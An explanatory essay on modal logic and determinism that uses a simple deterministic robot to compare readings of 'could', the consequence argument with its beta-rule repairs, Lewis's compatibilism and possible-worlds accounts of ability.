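# Could, can and determinism: modal logic and the options of an agent that searches

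## Possible worlds, determinism and the question of an agent's options

Modal logic is the study of reasoning with the words "necessarily" and "possibly" and, by extension, with related words such as "must", "can", "could" and "ought". Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. An agent that decides between several actions treats each of them as something it could do. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws settled which one it will take before it began to decide. An option here is an action that the agent treats, or should treat, as open when it decides. The puzzle is to explain what makes the actions it never takes options.

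Aristotle concluded that if everything happens of necessity, there would be no need to deliberate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* recounts. This worry became an engineering problem when McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what a program would need in order to decide by reasoning. People often decide by evaluating the results of the different actions they can do. A program that does the same needs an exact sense of "can" in which it has several alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". A common objection, which Yudkowsky (2008) expected to hear in response to *Possibility and Could-ness*, is that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did.

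A simple robot is enough to raise the problem. It stands in a corridor with a room at either end. The left room holds 1 unit of charge and the right room holds 3. The robot's program reads both numbers, compares them and drives to the room with more. So the robot goes right, and with the same readings it would go right every time. People who agree about what the robot did will still disagree about whether the sentence "it could have gone left" is true.

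### Worlds and accessibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) describes a possible world as a maximally specific way the world could have been. Possible worlds serve here as points at which sentences are true or false, and nothing below depends on whether they really exist.

Logicians need possible worlds because truth tables cannot handle "necessarily". A truth table works out the truth value of a complex sentence from the truth values of its parts. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, "dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, and only the first is necessarily true. Since a sentence's actual truth value doesn't settle whether it is necessarily true, logicians also look at its truth value at other worlds.

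Usually only some of those worlds are relevant. A person who complains that she has to pay her bills knows perfectly well that there are worlds where she doesn't pay; she is ignoring the ones where she incurs penalties. An accessibility relation records which worlds count as possible from a given world. Saul Kripke, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka first published accounts that put this relation at the centre, according to the encyclopedia.com article *Modal Logic*, and Kripke's proved much the most influential. A model then has three ingredients: a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a valuation, which gives each simple sentence a truth value at each world. Two symbols do the modal work:

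- □p ("box p") is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇p ("diamond p") is true at a world w if and only if p is true at some world accessible from w.

Possibility (◇) and necessity (□) can each be defined in terms of the other. To say that p is possible is to deny that not-p is necessary, so ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, where ¬ means "not".

Take a model with three worlds. The robot goes right in world a, goes left in world b, and stays where it is in world c. Each world is accessible from itself, b is also accessible from a, and there are no other links. Let L be the sentence "the robot goes left". L is false at a, but ◇L is true at a because L is true at b, and one accessible world where L is true is enough. World c is irrelevant because it is not accessible from a.

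In the same model, it is necessary at world a that the robot goes left or right, since it does one or the other at both accessible worlds. But it is not necessary that it goes left, or that it goes right. An agent with a real choice would seem to be in this kind of position, where it must take one of its options but no particular option is necessary.

If we delete the link from a to b and change nothing else, L is true at the same worlds as before, but ◇L is now false at a, because a can access only itself and L is false there. The truth of a "could" sentence therefore depends on the accessibility relation. Modal logic does not supply that relation, so somebody has to say what it stands for and defend that choice.

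### Two principles

Some principles hold whatever the relation is. The best known is K, after Kripke:

□(p→q) → (□p→□q)

If it is necessary that q holds whenever p does, and p is necessary, then q is necessary too. Suppose it is necessary that the robot gains 3 units if it enters the right room, and also necessary that it enters the right room. Then it is necessary that it gains 3 units. This follows because p is true at every accessible world, and q is true at every accessible world where p is true, so q is true at every accessible world. The result holds regardless of which worlds are accessible.

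The principle T is different:

p → ◇p

The formula p→◇p means that whatever is true is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on modal logic gives the principle as □p→p, meaning that whatever is necessary is true. It calls this axiom M and notes that some authors call the resulting system T. The two forms are equivalent. Substituting ¬p for p in □p→p gives □¬p→¬p, whose contrapositive is p→¬□¬p, which is p→◇p.

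T, the form □p→p, holds when every world is accessible from itself, and it can fail otherwise. If □ means "it ought to be that", T is plainly wrong, since what ought to happen often doesn't. For possibility in the ordinary sense, it is hard to see how T could fail, because the facts of a world can hardly exclude that same world. But if the robot went right, T implies only that it could go right and doesn't settle whether it could go left.

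### Determinism, prediction and fate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a working definition of determinism, on which natural law fixes how things go after a given time, given a specified way things are at that time. Here "fixes" means "logically entails", in a broad sense that includes mathematical consequence. A full description of the world at noon, together with the laws, would entail a description of the world at one o'clock, as axioms entail a theorem.

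The definition covers the whole world because local events alone don't guarantee what happens later. Suppose the robot reads 1, reads 3 and runs the comparison. These events are sufficient for it to turn right only if nobody picks it up, the power stays on, no asteroid hits, and so on without end. Even a complete description of the solar system would leave out whatever is on its way from further away. If nothing travels faster than light, determining what happens in one place a month from now requires the state of everything within a light-month of it.

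A deterministic program can run in a world that is not deterministic. McCarthy and Hayes worked with finite automata, idealised machines whose next state depends only on their present state and the signals they receive. Such a machine is deterministic in the sense that its starting state and its inputs over time together determine its behaviour. The corridor robot could be such a machine in a world where some events happen by chance, and a stray particle might flip a digit in one of the readings and send it left. We assume the harder case, in which the world around the robot is deterministic too.

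Determinism is different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. Pierre-Simon Laplace's famous 1820 statement of determinism invites the confusion, because he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in nature at one instant, and to which nothing, future or past, would be uncertain. Karl Popper went further and defined determinism in terms of prediction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism points out that no intelligence that is itself part of a world like ours could have enough computing power to make such predictions, and that in chaotic systems tiny differences in the starting state make even modest forecasts fail. Parts of a world can also be highly predictable even if the world is not deterministic. A technician with the robot's program and both readings can say where it will go and a passer-by can't, but this difference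 between them has no bearing on whether the robot is deterministic.

Philosophers use the word "fatalism" in two ways. Here it means the view that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, philosophers standardly use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) likewise objects to a dictionary entry that equates fatalism with the futility of action, and distinguishes fatalism from determinism on the ground that fatalism makes no reference to causation. Both usages are legitimate, but the second is awkward here because it is disputed whether a deterministic agent has the power to do otherwise, and defining fatalism in terms of that power would settle the dispute without an argument.

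In the sense adopted here, the two views are distinct, though the ancient Idle Argument was an attempt to connect them. According to this argument, you are fated either to recover from your illness or not to, and the outcome will come whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is futile. Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BCE, replied that you may be fated to recover *as a result of* seeing the doctor. The same reply applies to the robot in the corridor. It may have been fixed since the beginning of time that the robot would end up with 3 units, but that outcome was fixed through the robot's comparison of two numbers. If the charges had been swapped, the robot would have gone left. If it had gone left with the charges where they were, it would have ended up with 1 unit. Determinism does not support the idea that the robot would have had 3 units whichever way it went.

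Chrysippus's reply shows that deliberation can make a difference under determinism, but it does not explain how an agent can sensibly deliberate about an action that the laws of nature and the past rule out.

### Four ways to read the test sentence

"Could" and "cannot" have many senses in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on varieties of modality lists ten uses of "cannot", including the claims that nothing can travel faster than light, that you cannot castle while your king is in check, and that Fred cannot be the killer. In a dialogue from the same entry, Caesar says he could have left the palace because the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra agrees, but adds that he couldn't have left because he had promised to meet her. Both statements can be true, since "could" first concerns what the doors allowed and then what his promise allowed.

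*Possible Worlds*, a 2013 survey, treats something as possible in a given sense when it is true at some world that is possible in that sense. Each sense picks out its own subset of all the worlds. Four senses matter for the robot, and all of them concern the moment just before it moves, since afterwards everyone knows that it went right.

On the logical reading, "it could have gone left" is true if supposing that the robot went left involves no contradiction. It involves none, so the sentence is true. This condition is very easy to meet, since supposing that the robot passed through the wall involves no contradiction either.

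The physical reading is stricter. It makes the sentence true only if there is a world with the same laws and the same past in which the robot goes left. If the actual world is deterministic, there is no such world, and the sentence is false. The requirement of the same past matters because a world in which the left room held the 3 units breaks no law of nature, and in that world the robot goes left. If only the laws had to be the same, the sentence would therefore be true. In everyday use, "physically possible" can have either meaning.

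An epistemic possibility is something that may be true given what someone knows, so whether the sentence is true on the epistemic reading depends on whose knowledge is meant. It is true for the passer-by, who has not seen the readings and for all she knew the robot was about to go left, but false for the technician. The robot's own case is harder if it holds both readings in memory but has not yet compared them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines epistemic necessity in terms of ideal reasoning as well as evidence, and by that standard the robot's data already exclude going left. McCarthy and Hayes held instead that a program does not know what it has not yet computed, so going left would remain epistemically possible until the comparison finishes. The choice between these standards determines whether an agent that knows its own program can ever be uncertain about what it will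 do.

The ability reading concerns what the agent can do or bring about. On this reading the sentence is true, because the robot's motors work, the left door is open, and a command to turn left would take it to the left room. Ability differs from epistemic possibility, although English uses one word for both. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who admits that she could have a heart attack at any moment means that one may happen to her, not that she could bring one on whenever she chose.

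The readings are easier to distinguish if we change the example so that the left door is locked and neither the passer-by nor the robot has noticed.

| Reading of "it could have gone left" | Left door open | Left door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Logical: its going left involves no contradiction | True | True |
| Physical: the laws and the past permit it | False | False |
| Epistemic: what someone knows does not exclude it | True for the passer-by, false for the technician | True for the passer-by, false for the technician |
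| Ability: the agent can bring it about | True | False |

Only the ability reading responds to the lock in the way a designer would want, but it is also the least well defined of the four. "A command to turn left would take it there" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be so if something false were true, and the robot was never going to issue that command. A critic can fairly ask what kind of ability this is if the laws and the past rule out its exercise. Yudkowsky answers that a person can truly say "I could jump off the cliff" even though it is physically impossible that he will jump, provided that "could" describes where his actions would lead and leaves aside which of them he will choose. Much of the argument to come is about whether this answer defends options or changes the subject.

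McCarthy and Hayes advised against looking for a single best notion of "can", since several are useful and people use them, sometimes two in one sentence. That seems right about the English word, but it does not yet help an agent that needs a list of actions to choose from. The logical reading would include driving through walls, and the physical reading would leave only one entry. The epistemic reading gives a list that varies with the observer and includes accidents as well as actions. Reading "can" as ability gives a list of roughly the right size, but so far no rule for drawing it up.

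One question is whether any logic of "could" can give a deterministic agent more than one option and, if so, what its accessibility relation stands for. Another is what existing planning programs are doing when they mark outcomes as reachable. A planning program commonly does this as it searches, before it has chosen anything. The mark means that some sequence of actions in the program's model leads from the starting state to that outcome. The program is deterministic and will pick one plan, but it treats many outcomes as open during the search.

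## Why physical possibility leaves a deterministic agent one option

Determinism is a thesis about the laws and the past, so it most directly threatens the physical reading of "it could have gone left". In a model of that reading, each world is a complete state of the universe at one moment, and one state is accessible from another if and only if the laws allow the first to come right after the second. Under determinism every state has exactly one successor, whereas a state can have several if some events happen by chance. A set of worlds in which each world has exactly one accessible world is called a functional frame, because a mathematical function returns one output for each input.

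### How "possible" and "necessary" collapse

Suppose v is the only state accessible from w. Then "true at some accessible state" and "true at every accessible state" both amount to "true at v", so ◇p and □p are equivalent at w for every sentence p. Just before the robot moves, the only state that can come next is one in which it turns right. "It turns right" is therefore both possible and necessary, and "it turns left" is neither.

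An agent with a real choice seemed to be one that must take one of its options, although no particular option is necessary. No agent in a functional frame is in that position. If it is necessary at w that the robot turns left or right, then it turns left or right at v, the only state accessible from w, so whichever it does at v is necessary at w. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because only one state lies any given number of steps away. A more complex program makes no difference either, since a robot that deliberated for a year would still have only one accessible state at every step.

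The principle T, that whatever is true is possible, fails in this model, since the robot may be at rest now but moving in the only state that can follow. T holds again if we let the worlds be whole histories, and count a history as accessible when it has the actual laws and the actual state just before the robot moves. But under determinism only the actual history qualifies, so p, ◇p and □p are equivalent, which means that whatever happens is necessary and nothing else is possible.

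A planning program could hardly use this relation to list its options, because to find the single option it would have to work out what it was going to decide.

### Letting in more worlds

The obvious remedy is to drop the requirement that the past be the same and count every history that obeys the actual laws. "It could go left" is then true, because in some of those histories the charges are the other way round.

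Any history that obeys the laws and has the robot go left at noon must differ from the actual history at every earlier moment, though the differences may be tiny. Suppose the two histories matched at some moment before noon. Determinism would then make them match at noon as well, and the robot would go right in both.

This relation also allows far too much. In *Ginet's Principle*, the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2025) considers the claim that he is able to be in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now. In many possible worlds with the actual laws, he set out some time ago and is there in thirty seconds. But in his actual position, he would be claiming miraculous powers. An agent may therefore be unable to perform an action from its actual position even if some history consistent with the laws contains that action.

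In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Steward (2006) describes how Daniel Dennett treats J. L. Austin's question whether he could have holed a short putt that he missed. If we consider only worlds exactly like ours just before the putt, determinism leaves one world, and Austin misses in it. Dennett would also consider worlds that differ from ours in a few very minor respects, and say that Austin could have holed the putt if he holes it in one of them. Dennett thinks that considering only identical worlds is useless for understanding what things can do, since it would mean that a steamship now making 20 knots can travel only at 20 knots.

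He is right about steamships. But Steward points out that "only one future is possible" and "other futures are possible" are consistent here only because they are about different sets of worlds. An incompatibilist, someone who holds that determinism excludes the ability to do otherwise, can accept both. In the robot's case, a nearby world might be one where the left sensor reads 4 and the robot goes left. This shows that the robot responds to its readings, but it leaves open whether the robot could have gone left with readings of 1 and 3.

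David Lewis gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He held that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, which were capable of it, unlike an ape's, but he couldn't relative to a wider set of facts that included his never having learnt any. Similarly, the robot can go left relative to the facts about its motors and the door, but it can't once those facts also include its program and both readings.

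This explains how two people can agree on all the facts about the robot and disagree only in words. It does not explain which facts an agent may ignore when it lists its options. Someone who ignores the lock on a door will conclude that she can leave, and she will be wrong in the sense that matters to her. Incompatibilists argue that ignoring the past and the laws of nature is the same sort of mistake.

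### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen set the argument out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), and Hausmann (2025) restates it in *How to Make Beta Better*. It uses an operator N. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. To apply it to the corridor, we have to let "no one" cover the robot too. Two rules govern the operator:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
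- Beta: from Np and N(p→q), infer Nq.

The box in alpha stands for logical necessity, which is truth at all possible worlds without restriction. Alpha is hard to doubt, since nobody has a choice about whether 3 is greater than 1. Beta also looks right at first. If no one has a choice about whether the corridor floods, and no one has a choice about whether the robot short-circuits if the corridor floods, then it seems no one has a choice about whether the robot short-circuits.

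Let Past be a full description of the world at some time long before any agents existed, let Laws be all the laws of nature joined together, and let Act be the sentence "the robot goes right".

| Line | Sentence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((Past & Laws) → Act) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(Past → (Laws → Act)) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(Past → (Laws → Act)) | Line 2, by alpha |
| 4 | N(Past) | Premise |
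| 5 | N(Laws → Act) | Lines 3 and 4, by beta |
| 6 | N(Laws) | Premise |
| 7 | N(Act) | Lines 5 and 6, by beta |

The derivation doesn't depend on the robot, and any true sentence could replace Act. So if determinism is true, the premises are true and the rules are valid, no one has ever had a choice about anything.

The consequence argument is stronger than an appeal to the functional frame alone. Someone who says that the robot could not go left because only one future is physically possible has chosen the strict accessibility relation, and Lewis can choose another. The consequence argument instead starts from two claims about choice that most people accept before they have thought about determinism.

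### The coin that nobody tossed

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that beta is invalid. They began by noticing that alpha and beta together let us infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. It is a truth of logic that if p, then if q, then p and q, so by alpha no one has a choice about it. Applying beta with Np gives N(q→(p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q).

Suppose I have a coin that I could toss, but I leave it in my pocket. The coin doesn't fall heads (p), and I have no choice about that, since I can't make a coin fall heads. It doesn't fall tails (q) either, and I have no choice about that for the same reason. But I do have a choice about whether p and q are both true, because I could have tossed the coin. So Np and Nq are true, but N(p & q) is false. Since alpha seems clearly valid, the problem must be with beta. Van Inwagen acknowledged this in 2000, as Uzquiano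 notes in *The Consequence Argument*.

Erik Carlson found a version that is a direct counterexample to beta, quoted in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson 2017). Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q "the coin is not tossed". I can't ensure that p is false. I can't ensure that p→q is false either, because the coin would have to be tossed and land tails. But I can ensure that q is false by tossing the coin.

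These examples assume that no fact settles how the untossed coin would have landed. Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals includes conditional excluded middle, on which either the coin would have landed heads if I had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have landed heads, I was able to make "it does not fall heads" false by tossing it, so Np is false on one reading of "choice". *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample works only for someone who rejects this principle and reads "no choice about" in a certain way, and shows that beta is valid on Stalnaker's theory. An argument for incompatibilism would still be better if it did not depend on a disputed theory of counterfactuals.

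### Van Inwagen's repair

Van Inwagen responded by changing what N means. In the new sense, Np is true if p is true and no one is, or ever has been, able to act in such a way that p *might* then have been false. I am able to toss the coin, and if I did, it might fall heads, so N does not apply to "the coin does not fall heads". For the same reason, it does not apply to "the coin does not fall tails", so both premises of the coin case are now false.

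Hausmann proves that beta is valid for the new operator. If Np and N(p→q) both hold, then p and "if p then q" would both still be true whichever action within their power anyone performed. Together these entail q, so q would also be true in every such case, and therefore Nq holds. The proof needs little more than a principle from the standard logic of counterfactuals, that if some claims would all be true in a given case, whatever follows from them would be true too.

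The repair works because the new N is a box. It means truth at the actual world and at every world that might be actual if someone did something they were able to do. Beta is then principle K, which holds for every accessibility relation. The old N was not a box of this kind, so K did not guarantee that Beta held for it.

The repaired argument is valid, but its premises are now stronger. N(Laws) now requires that no one can do anything such that the laws *might* then have been different, rather than only that no one can do anything such that they *would* have been. The new operator also has strange consequences, which Hausmann illustrates with a barber, Bart, who shaves himself. If being able to falsify a sentence means being able to do something such that it might then be false, Bart can falsify "2+2=5" by shaving, because he does shave and the sentence is false. Lewis thought such oddities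 harmless in a term of art, provided that some meaning of the term did what the argument required. Benjamin Schnieder replied that the argument is persuasive largely because its premises are plausible as they stand, so they should not be replaced with technical ones. Schnieder seems right about the argument's appeal, though its validity is unaffected. Hausmann leaves open whether the strengthened premises are true.

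Gustafsson shows that only one premise needs strengthening. Suppose no one is able to act so that the past might have been different, and no one is able to act so that the laws would have been different. Then, he argues, if determinism is true, no one is able to act so that any truth would have been false. Suppose, for contradiction, that the robot were able to act so that it would not go right. If it acted that way, the past would still have been as it was. But the past and the laws together entail that the robot goes right, so if it went left with the past unchanged, the laws would have been different. That contradicts the premise about the laws.

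This version matters for anyone with a "Humean" view of laws, on which laws describe what happens but do not make it happen. A Humean can easily deny that the laws are fixed in the "might" sense, because shortly after any action it may still be open what the laws will turn out to be. It is harder to believe that someone can act so that the laws *would* have been different, and Gustafsson's argument requires the Humean to reject only this claim.

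Van Inwagen's own 2025 version also leads to the functional frame. He calls a world a might-world if it might be actual if someone did something they are able to do. He assumes that every might-world has the actual laws and shares at least one momentary state with the actual world. He defines determinism as the claim that only the actual world meets both conditions. The actual world is therefore the only might-world, and no one is able to do anything other than what they do. The collapse here follows from claims about ability, not from our earlier choice of a strict accessibility relation. A compatibilist, who thinks that the ability to do otherwise can exist under determinism, has to reject one of the two assumptions.

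### Lewis on breaking the laws

Lewis answered the original argument in 1981, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, fifteen years before the coin example appeared. Van Inwagen calls the paper "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism", in a passage quoted in a review of his collected essays, *Thinking about Free Will*.

Lewis distinguishes a weak and a strong ability to break a law. I have the weak ability if I can do something such that, if I did it, some actual law would have been broken. I have the strong ability if I can do something that would itself break a law or cause an event that did. Lewis thinks that a deterministic agent can have the weak ability, but that nobody has the strong one.

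The difference lies in when the law would have failed. Lewis held that if the robot had gone left, the past would have been as it actually was until shortly before the turn, when a small event contrary to the actual laws would have occurred, perhaps a digit flipping during the comparison. (The theory of counterfactuals behind this comes up later.) The turn would not have caused the flip, because the flip would have come first. Uzquiano explains in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, course notes that share the title of Lewis's paper, that the resulting world has slightly different laws from ours and that the act is consistent with them. By contrast, if the robot drove faster than light, its driving would itself break a law.

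Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will* that the effect on the consequence argument depends on which sense of ability N uses. If having a choice about the laws requires only the weak ability, the premise N(Laws) is false. If it requires the strong ability, the premise is true but beta is invalid, because no one can cause the past or the laws to be otherwise, yet the robot's turning left would by itself falsify "the robot goes right". Either way, line 7 does not follow from anything Lewis has to accept.

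Lewis's position commits him to denying a principle that Pruss (2010) states in *Lewis on what we can do*: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle is easy to deny in this form, because 7 would still be prime if the robot drove right, but the robot can't make 7 prime. It is much more plausible when restricted to things that are not already so, because the usual evidence that someone can bring something about is that it would come about if they did something they can do. Lewis has to say that law-breaking is an exception because it would have come before the act. That reason is principled, but it depends on his placing the miracle before the act.

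### What incompatibilists say in return

Gustafsson disputes that placement. Lewis treats only the remote past as fixed, since he allows that things would have been slightly different just before the act. But the remote past seems to be outside our control because it is past, not because it is remote. If so, everything up to the moment of acting is equally outside our control. Suppose the robot's memory already contains "right is greater" at the instant before the motors start, and we hold that instant fixed. Then there is no earlier moment at which a digit could flip. If the robot went left, the turn itself would break the laws, so the ability to go left would be the strong ability that Lewis said nobody has.

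Gustafsson adds a problem about luck. If an agent had acted differently though everything just before the act was the same, including its character and reasoning, it is hard to see what would explain the different action. The difference seems due more to chance than to the agent. Gustafsson grants that these difficulties may have solutions.

I think the luck problem is the more telling of the two for a machine that is supposed to choose for reasons. A robot that went left while its memory recorded "right is greater" would be malfunctioning, and no designer wants that on a list of options. But Lewis can use this point in his own defense. When we say the robot could have gone left, we care about a left turn that its own comparison would have produced, so we have to let the comparison come out differently. This helps him only if the robot is able to make a turn whose antecedents would have been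 different, which the incompatibilist denies.

Van Inwagen objects that this kind of compatibilism credits people with an ability to work miracles. Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws already determine that Tim will have a third martini at 7:07. A compatibilist may still hold that Tim is able to stop at two, but then Tim is able to do something that he will not do unless a causally impossible event happens first. *Are we free to work miracles?* replies that van Inwagen's definition of a miracle is too broad, because the lawful effects of a miracle are not themselves miracles. On this view, if a digit flipped miraculously and a left turn followed from it, only the flip would be a miracle.

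Van Inwagen is willing to drop the word, and offers a case without it. Suppose you believe that determinism is true and that people can nevertheless do otherwise. You also believe, perhaps because a time traveller told you, that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question. A friend whose life depends on the answer begs you to promise to say "No". You would like to explain that you couldn't keep the promise, but your own philosophy implies that you may well be *able* to say "No". Van Inwagen is not sure what the best explanation of your refusal would be. One possible explanation is that making a promise requires some confidence that you will keep it, as well as the ability to keep it. That would explain the refusal without denying the ability.

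Van Inwagen also gives the compatibilist a good defence. Suppose that the past and the laws determine that a certain window pane will never break. It would still break if a brick hit it, and in that case nothing would have determined that it would never break. Tim's ability to stop at two may be no stranger than that. Van Inwagen also rejects an argument from his teacher Richard Taylor, who thought that an ability is not real if determinism guarantees it will go unused, because no one could obey the command to exercise it. Van Inwagen replies that, by the same reasoning, no one could do anything they are not actually going to do, since no one can obey the command "Do something that isn't one of the things you're actually going to do". He concludes that the issue cannot be resolved and that philosophers can only weigh the drawbacks of each position.

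Other philosophers think Lewis answered the consequence argument but left a problem unsolved. Nelson, in *Breakin' the Law*, holds that the appeal to law-breaking adequately answers that argument but not a stronger worry, that determinism robs us of control. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against the charge that acting freely under determinism requires an ability to perform miracles, but argues that his view of laws gives him no way to rule out that we have such an ability.

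Suppose that the left door is locked, so the robot can't get into the left room. A small miracle a moment earlier could have opened the lock, and the robot would then have broken no law by going in. Lewis relies on this same pattern when the door is open. His distinction removes an obstacle to saying that the robot is able to go left, but it does not explain why the robot has that ability when the door is open and lacks it when the door is locked. Beebee thinks that a broadly conditional account of abilities would mend Lewis's position. Such an account explains what an agent can do by what it would do if, for example, it chose to. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts.

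## What a logic of "can" has to get right

Lewis's reply to the consequence argument lacked a general account of ability, and logicians and linguists have proposed several. These accounts easily distinguish an open door from a locked one, but differ on cases involving luck, guesswork and phobias. Most of the later ones can't be applied to a case without a list of the actions available to the agent.

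### "Can" as a restricted diamond

The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in 1977 and 1981 that "can" always means ◇, and that context determines which worlds ◇ ranges over. As Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) explain in *Agentive Modals*, context supplies some facts to hold fixed and a standard for ranking the worlds where those facts hold. "Susie can swim" is true if and only if Susie swims in at least one of the top-ranked worlds. If the standard comes from a set of rules, "can" expresses permission. If the facts are what somebody knows, it expresses epistemic possibility. For ability, the facts held fixed are usually the agent's circumstances and certain features of its make-up. Lewis's remarks about speaking Finnish rest on the same idea.

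This gives the right answer for the robot, whether the left door is open or locked. But the condition is often too easy to meet. Susie is a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board. She asks to take her parent's throw and says, "I can hit the bullseye". The theory counts her claim as true because her circumstances and make-up are compatible with a bullseye, but the claim doesn't seem true. Mandelkern and colleagues argue that considering only normal worlds, to exclude the bullseye, would also exclude things Susie can do. She can certainly utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", although that would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting a bullseye.

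Holding more facts fixed causes a different problem, which Mandelkern (2024) describes in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*. Suppose Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, more or less at random. If we hold enough fixed to make "Susie can hit a bullseye" false, "Susie cannot hit a bullseye" becomes true. But nobody should assert that she cannot hit a bullseye when she might still hit one.

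### Luck and the pack of cards

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that no choice of accessible worlds would solve the problem. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976), he asked whether the logic of abilities follows the same rules as the logic of possibility. He replaced "can" with "can bring it about that" to get an operator that applies to whole sentences.

Kenny's first objection is to T, the principle that whatever is true is possible. Applied to ability, T means that whoever does something can do it. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and still lack the ability to hit it. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time. He took each correct guess as a counterexample to T. He allowed that a single success may show ability if the task is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife across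 Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope.

Kratzer's theory cannot easily give up T. As Mandelkern notes, T could fail only if context could hold fixed things that are not facts.

The darts example also depends on which kind of ability is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a ball and racquet. Kenny's darts player plainly lacks the general ability, but it is less clear that he was unable to hit the bull's-eye on that throw. The question about the robot concerns specific ability, since we want to know whether it could have gone left on this occasion.

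Kenny's second objection does not depend on luck in this way. Take this principle:

◇(p∨q) → (◇p∨◇q)

Under any accessibility relation, if "p or q" is true at some accessible world, then p is true at that world or q is, so at least one of them is possible. Suppose someone offers you a shuffled pack, face down. You can draw a card that is red or black, since every card is one or the other, but you can't draw a red card on request, or a black one. If that is right, the "can" of ability is not ◇ under any accessibility relation. Kenny concluded that possible worlds could not capture the logic of ability.

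### Brown's repair

Mark Brown accepted Kenny's example but not his conclusion. In *On the Logic of Ability* (1988), he replaced the accessibility relation with a relation between a world and sets of worlds, which he called clusters. We can think of each cluster as the possible outcomes of one action. An agent can bring it about that p if and only if p is true at every world in some relevant cluster. So ability requires an available action that guarantees p, though that action may leave much else open.

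Suppose you have to draw one card from a full pack. Your only available action is drawing, which has 52 possible outcomes, one for each card. "The card is red or black" is true in all 52, so you can bring that about. "The card is red" is true in only 26, so you can't bring that about, and the same goes for black. The principle that Kenny attacked therefore fails, as he wanted. T fails too, because the card you draw may be red even though the draw didn't guarantee it.

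Brown's "can" combines features of ◇ and □, as the table shows.

| Principle | ◇ | □ | Brown's "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p is true, p has the operator | Yes, if every world is accessible from itself | No | No |
| If "p or q" has the operator, p has it or q has it | Yes | No | No |
| If p has the operator and q has it, "p and q" has it | No | Yes | No |
| If p entails q and p has the operator, q has it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

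The third principle fails for Brown when an agent can either draw a card or leave the pack alone, because no action guarantees both. Principle K also fails in this case. Leaving the pack alone guarantees "if I draw a card, it is red", because the agent then draws no card. Drawing guarantees "I draw a card", but no action guarantees a red card.

The fourth principle, closure, holds because an action that guarantees p also guarantees whatever follows from p. Some philosophers think it should fail. Kenny said that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not that Moscow either is or isn't destroyed. An unsigned essay, *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012), adapts another case from Benjamin Schnieder. Susan has a gun and is facing Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger. She can bring it about that the species is extinct. That entails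 that every Tasmanian tiger other than Tim is dead, so by closure she can bring that about too, though she has no influence over the others. Both examples use outcomes that would hold whatever the agent did. We could exclude such outcomes by definition, as some seeing-to-it-that logics do, but closure would then fail.

Brown's account has more trouble with "cannot but", as in "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie", which means that Ginger will eat one whatever she tries to do. If "cannot but do A" means "not able not to do A", then on Brown's definition it is true whenever no available action guarantees that A won't happen. Suppose again that you have to draw a card. Drawing doesn't guarantee that the card won't be red, so the definition implies that you cannot but draw a red card and, by the same reasoning, that you cannot but draw a black one. Both conclusions are false, and they are also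 incompatible.

Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* keeps Brown's condition for "can" and adds a stricter one for "can't". "You can't draw a red card" requires that no available action have an outcome in which you draw one. So in the card case we can affirm neither that you can draw a red card nor that you can't. "You cannot but draw a red card" is false, because in 26 outcomes you don't draw one.

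Like Kratzer, Willer wants "can" to have the same basic meaning in all its uses. On his account, every "can" ranges over sets of worlds. For permission and epistemic possibility, each set describes a single state of affairs completely, so if "p or q" holds throughout the set, then p holds throughout it or q does. An action usually leaves some details open, so the same step fails for ability. He points out that the step looks fine again if we talk about the dart instead of the player. If the dart can hit the board, it can hit the top half or it can hit the bottom half, because saying that a dart can hit something doesn't imply that it can aim.

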